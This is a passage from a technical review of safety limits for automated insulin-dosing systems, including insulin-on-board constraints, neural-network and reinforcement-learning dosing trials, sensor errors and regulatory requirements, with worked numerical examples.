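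Suppose glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. A system that suspends insulin at 70 mg/dL would stop it after 20 minutes, while one that uses a 30-minute forecast would predict 50 and stop it now. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, the earlier stop withholds an extra third of a unit. If each unit lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, as in the earlier stacking example, this prevents a drop of only 10 mg/dL. The three surplus units in that example would lower glucose by 90. Suspension therefore works well against a slow drift but can't make up for a large bolus, which is why pumps also need a limit on the insulin already active.

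### Checking a dose against active insulin

Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, estimate insulin on board with a model that has two compartments:

dC₁/dt = u − KC₁, dC₂/dt = K(C₁ − C₂) and IOB = C₁ + C₂.

Insulin enters the first compartment at rate u, moves to the second and then leaves. K determines how fast this happens. For a single bolus of D units, the equations give

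IOB(t) = D(1 + Kt)e^(−Kt).

If 1/K is 50 minutes, 66% of a bolus is still active after one hour, 31% after two, 13% after three and 5% after four.

In the stacking example, the patient receives 4 units at a glucose of 240 mg/dL, with a target of 120. On this curve, 2.65 units are still active an hour later and glucose has fallen to about 200. A policy that uses only glucose proposes another 2.65 units. If a shield limits active insulin to 4 units, it allows 4 − 2.65 = 1.35 units. Without food, glucose then falls to about 80 instead of 40.

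A fixed limit works less well at lower glucose levels. If glucose is 130 and no insulin is active, the same limit allows 4 units, which would lower glucose to 10. A better check takes the glucose reading into account:

u ≤ (G − 70)/S − IOB,

where G is glucose and S is the fall in glucose per unit of insulin. At 130 this allows at most 2 units. It is the toy model's safety rule in real units, and it shares the same weakness, since exercise or a wrong value of S can still cause a low.

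Pumps can also have a maximum delivery rate, which protects against a single absurdly large command but does not account for insulin already delivered. A constant rate of r eventually produces 2r/K units of active insulin. If 1/K is 50 minutes, a maximum of 3 units an hour lets active insulin build up to 5 units, which would be far too much for a patient near 100 mg/dL.

### A limit that moves the glucose target

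The safety auxiliary feedback element, or SAFE layer, handles excess insulin indirectly. Instead of blocking a dose, it raises the glucose target that the controller aims for, and the controller responds by giving less insulin. Bertachi and colleagues describe its switching rule as

σ = (IOB − L) + τ d(IOB − L)/dt,

where L is the limit on active insulin and τ is a time constant. When σ is above zero, the layer adds a fixed amount to the target, and a filter smooths the change. The second term lets the layer act early. For example, suppose L is 3 units, active insulin is 2.8 units and rising by 0.02 units a minute, and τ is 15 minutes. Then σ = −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the layer intervenes before active insulin reaches the limit.

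The limit doesn't always hold, because a meal bolus can exceed it. The system delivers the bolus first, and the layer then stops the pump until active insulin falls below L, which takes about 90 minutes. Suppose a patient announces 60 g of carbohydrate but eats only 30 g. At one unit per 10 g, the bolus is 3 units too large. With a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, stopping the pump for 90 minutes withholds 1.5 units. But the system has already added an hour's basal insulin to the bolus, so the pause offsets only half a unit of the excess. A false meal announcement can therefore largely bypass the protection.

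In a trial that Bertachi and colleagues summarise, 20 people with type 1 diabetes used a controller with this layer after a 60 g meal. They spent less time with high glucose than on their usual pump therapy, with no increase in hypoglycaemia. No group used the controller without the layer, so the trial can't show how much the layer contributed.

### Limits that adapt

The trial used one limit for each patient, set to the active insulin expected 90 minutes after the meal bolus. This limit is too high at night. With the numbers above, about 3.2 units of the 7-unit bolus are still active after 90 minutes. The basal insulin alone keeps only about 1.7 units active, so a limit above 3 units would let the controller nearly double the patient's active insulin during sleep.

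Bertachi and colleagues therefore designed a limit that changes during the day. Between meals, it is 1.3 times the active insulin that the patient's usual basal rate would produce, or 1.1 times at night. For a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, these limits are about 2.2 and 1.8 units. After a meal, the program waits 1.5 minutes for each gram of carbohydrate. If glucose is still above a threshold, the program raises the limit to the current level of active insulin so the controller can maintain that level. The limit returns to normal once glucose has come down. In simulation, this method reduced the time spent with low glucose. Bertachi and colleagues did not test it on patients.

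The adaptive limit depends more on the glucose sensor than the fixed one does. If the sensor reads falsely high after a meal, the controller gives more insulin and the adaptive limit allows it to. A second, absolute limit that does not depend on the sensor would reduce this risk.

Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues (2022), in *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas*, account for uncertainty about how long insulin lasts. They let its rate constant, K, vary by 30% in either direction and calculate upper and lower bounds on active insulin. With 1/K at 50 minutes, 31% of a bolus should still be active after two hours, but the bounds are 18% and 50%, or 0.7 and 2 units of a 4-unit bolus.

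The interval layer is less cautious than a strict shield, which would always assume the upper bound. It uses the bounds to generate several possible limits on active insulin, then chooses one based on current glucose, its trend and an estimate of how far the patient has departed from the model. It multiplies the controller's dose by a number between 0 and 1 to stay within that limit.

In simulations of ten virtual adults, the layer raised time in the normal glucose range from 83.8% to 92.7% and reduced time with low glucose from 2.1% to zero. Villa-Tamayo and colleagues had fitted the controller's model to the same ten, so these results are weaker evidence than the 20-person trial of the fixed limit.

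### A neural network that copies a controller

In a randomised crossover trial published in 2024, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues tested a neural-network artificial pancreas. The network had learned to copy an established controller that plans doses with a model of the patient, rather than to search for a better dosing policy. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report that the training data covered about 4.5 million simulated days. The trial's protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), classes both the network and the original controller as investigational devices.

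Fifteen adults took part, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*. Each spent 20 hours in a hotel on the network and 20 hours on the original controller, in random order. Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.3% with the original. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original, and there were no adverse events. The network took 1.4 milliseconds to calculate a dose, compared with 8.3 for the original, which would make it easier to run on a pump.

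When both programs received the same inputs, their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. That is reassuring about ordinary use but is weak evidence about rare errors. Over 300 hours (15 people for 20 hours each), the differences add up to about 9 units, which could come from thousands of tiny errors or from one error of 9 units. Nothing suggests that the network made such a large error, but a shield would need a bound on the largest error.

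A later system, AIDANET, also replaces a controller with a small network. In a pilot trial, six adults used it at home for a week with remote safety monitoring and spent 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of the network's small automatic boluses were within 0.032 units of the original controller's, with no differences when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. This figure is more informative than an average difference, but if the system doses every five minutes, about three doses a day fall outside that margin.

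These trials support the view in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2026) that machine learning's near-term role may be to make proven controllers more efficient. They provide no evidence about policies that learn new dosing strategies. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a separate safety controller, but its policy learns from a patient simulator.

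### A reinforcement-learning policy on a hospital ward

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a policy that had learned to choose insulin doses for hospital patients. They trained a patient model on the records of people with type 2 diabetes, then trained the policy on those records and on treatment courses that the model generated. The full dataset, including the parts kept for testing, covered 12,981 patients and 119,941 treatment days. The training objective rewarded good glucose control and penalised differences from the doctors' doses.

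Wang and colleagues say that learning from the doctors' doses was meant to guarantee safe states, but a training penalty can't rule out any dose. The reward also gives all low glucose readings the same minimum score of −1, whether the reading is 69 mg/dL or 40. The policy could choose doses from 1 to 40 units, a range too wide to protect most patients. As described, the range doesn't include zero, so withholding an injection would be up to the doctor.

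The patient model would also be a poor basis for a strict shield, because its glucose predictions were off by an average of 38 mg/dL on patients from the training hospitals and 41 mg/dL on others. Both errors are much larger than the 10 mg/dL margin used in the forecasting shield of Kwon and colleagues.

The trial treated 16 patients for up to five days. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any recommendation. The hospital provided standard meals, kept other diabetes drugs unchanged and scheduled no exercise. Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 in the last 24, while time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had a severe low, defined as a finger-prick reading below 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help.

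The trial had no control group. The patients entered hospital with poorly controlled diabetes, and regular meals and close attention would probably have improved their glucose under ordinary care too. Doctors also rejected 9.8% of the recommendations. Those may have been the dangerous ones, or the doctors may have been too cautious. The trial therefore tested the policy together with the doctors, so it can't show how safe the policy would be alone.

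### Later trials

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, randomised 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to five days of insulin doses recommended by a program or set by senior diabetes specialists. Doctors reviewed the program's recommendations each morning and adopted 752 of 760. The program uses machine learning but is not described as reinforcement learning, so this trial is not a direct successor to the earlier one.

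Time in range was 76.4% with the program and 73.6% with the specialists, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points. The program therefore met the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists, which allowed a shortfall of up to 6 points, or 86 minutes a day. Patients spent 3.3% of the time between 54 and 70 mg/dL with the program and 3.1% with the specialists, and no one had a reading below 40. These are good results, although both groups missed the goal Olsen and colleagues recommend for hospital patients, which is no time below 70.

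*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a home trial in 84 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected insulin several times a day. They were randomised to an app with weekly dose adjustments or to the same app without them. After 12 weeks, HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months, had improved by 0.4 percentage points more in the group with adjustments. There were no episodes of severe low blood glucose. The group with adjustments had more adverse events (22 compared with 4), but more than half of them were upper respiratory illnesses.

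This trial's safety rule required a clinician to approve any dose setting that differed by more than 30% from the starting setting or the last approved one. Three weekly increases of 10% compound to 33%, so the rule would flag the third. The monitor needs to store only the last approved setting. But each approval resets the comparison, so three approved increases of 30% would more than double the dose (1.3³ = 2.2). A fixed maximum would prevent that. Clinicians reviewed 50 flagged changes and approved them all unchanged.

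The table below covers the people in these trials who used a learned or adaptive program. Its last column gives the highest per-person risk of a severe low that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with observing none.

| Trial | People using the program | Length | Human check on doses | Highest risk consistent with no severe lows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovatchev and colleagues | 15 | 20 hours | None for each automatic dose | 18% |
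| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Up to 5 days | Doctor, twice a day | 17% |
| Ying and colleagues | 75 | 5 days | Doctor, once a day | 4% |
| Kobayati and colleagues | 42 | 12 weeks | Clinician for large changes; patient could override | 7% |

The true risks are probably much lower than these limits. But none of these trials was large enough to rule out a severe low in one patient in 50, which would be a serious problem on a busy ward.

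### Evidence for the safety layer itself

In most of these trials, nobody measured how often a safety limit changed a dose. But Rodrigues and colleagues report that in the trial of PEPPER, an adaptive bolus calculator, safety limits constrained a median of 5% of bolus recommendations. At four meal boluses a day, that is about one every five days. This shows that the limits were active in ordinary use, but not that they prevented any harm. Time in range was 62.5% with the complete system and 58.4% with a standard calculator, which was not a significant improvement.

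A trial by Jacobs and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement by putting a learned safety layer around more conventional controllers. The layer was a neural network that predicted low glucose and suspended insulin. The trial compared two systems that adjust insulin for exercise. Over 76 hours, people spent 0.96% of the time below 70 mg/dL with one system and 1.3% with the other, with no adverse events. Because both systems used the safety layer, the comparison can't isolate its effect.

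Researchers could randomise patients to the same policy with and without a limit, but this is hard to justify if they expect the limit to prevent injuries. The trial would also need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the risk of a severe low from 2% to 1%. Time with blood glucose below 70 mg/dL is easier to study because every patient contributes data, but it is only a substitute for severe lows.

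A cheaper approach is to run the unshielded policy in the background and record the doses it would have given. Kovatchev and colleagues similarly ran both controllers on the same inputs. The log would show how many doses the shield reduced and by how much. Estimating the effects of the larger doses would still require a patient model.

### Doctors and patients as a safety layer

In Ying and colleagues' trial, doctors overrode only about 1% of recommendations. This may mean that nearly all the recommendations were good, or that the doctors had stopped looking closely. The glucose results support the first explanation, but they can't show whether a doctor would have caught a rare, dangerous dose. To measure that, researchers could insert incorrect recommendations into a simulated ward round and count how many the doctors reject.

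Before their trial, Wang and colleagues had doctors review 40 recommendations twice, at least two weeks apart. The share the doctors adopted rose to 77.5% in the second review, which Wang and colleagues interpret as growing trust. Trust is useful if the program is reliable, but the doctors' review is a weak defence against rare errors if it becomes more lenient as they get used to the program.

Patients can reject recommended doses more often than doctors do. In a 12-week trial of ABC4D, another adaptive calculator, participants accepted 78.7% of its meal doses, compared with 93.5% from a standard calculator, and they tended to take less insulin than ABC4D recommended. ABC4D did not improve glucose control. In the trial by Kobayati and colleagues, participants overrode 41 of 504 recommendations, or 8%. A monitor therefore has to record the dose the patient took rather than the recommended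 dose.

Some entries may not describe real events. When their glucose was low, one participant in that trial entered 15 or 20 g of carbohydrate to find out how much they could eat before the app recommended a unit of insulin. A program that treated every entry as a meal would track food the patient never ate, so the app needs a clear way to separate questions from records.

### Sensor errors, alarms and fallbacks

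A correctly set limit can still fail if the glucose sensor is inaccurate. Blauw and colleagues cite studies in which the better sensors were off by an average of 11–12%. If the true glucose is 65 mg/dL and the sensor reads 12% too high, it shows 73, and a pump set to stop at 70 keeps delivering insulin. Sensors were also less accurate at low glucose levels, where accuracy matters most. More recently, Kobayati and colleagues compared two types of sensor worn by the same eight people and found that one gave more low readings and fewer high ones.

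Falsely low readings are usually less urgent than falsely high ones. When a person sleeps on a sensor, the pressure can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes. If the pump stops for half an hour at a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, the patient misses half a unit, which raises glucose by about 15 mg/dL in the earlier example. But repeated false lows would add up, and a long interruption of insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

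Blauw and colleagues recommend an alarm when sensor data are lost and, if the loss lasts more than 10 to 20 minutes, a return to the patient's usual basal rate. This fallback is reasonable when glucose is stable, but it could be dangerous if the signal disappeared while glucose was falling and a large bolus was still active. Because an insulin-on-board counter doesn't need the sensor, a shield with one could delay the return to the basal rate until enough of the bolus had worn off.

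In the two hospital trials, sensors recorded glucose for the researchers, but doctors did not use the readings for treatment. Wang and colleagues also left the sensor alarms off. The doctors relied on finger-prick tests, which staff did seven times a day in that trial and before meals and at bedtime in the later one. The sensors could therefore record low glucose between tests that nobody treated at the time. This was a defensible way to test dosing from routine measurements, but a hospital that already has the sensors could use them as an additional safety layer.

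Someone also has to be responsible for each fallback. On a ward, the program can stop recommending insulin and page a doctor, but the hospital must decide who answers and how quickly. At home, the patient usually has to eat sugar, replace a sensor or take over the dosing, perhaps after being woken by the alarm. If the safety case relies on a response within 15 minutes, it should include evidence that patients can respond that quickly at night.

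### What regulators ask for

Regulators assess the whole device, including its sensor, pump, software and instructions. Blauw and colleagues describe ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate and control their risks, and monitor whether the controls work. For an artificial pancreas, the main hazards are too much and too little insulin. The clinical requirement is that the device should not increase the rate of severe low glucose, severe high glucose or ketoacidosis. A separate standard, IEC 60601-1-10, covers the development of closed-loop controllers for medical equipment.

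In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration placed these systems in class III, its highest risk category, and generally expected clinical data before approval. In 2019 it created a class II category for insulin controllers that work with compatible pumps and sensors. These devices must meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. The agency can also authorise a manufacturer's plan for specified future changes to an algorithm, so that each planned change does not need a new application. This matters for learned policies because retraining can change the doses that a safety limit must handle.

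A proof that a shield enforces its dose limit could help show that a risk control works as designed, but developers would still need evidence about how the complete device affects patients. Blauw and colleagues note that combining components can create new safety problems, and that simulating the whole system may help find them before clinical testing.

None of the trials described here used a shield that an algorithm derived from a formal specification, and there is no known published example of one in routine clinical use.
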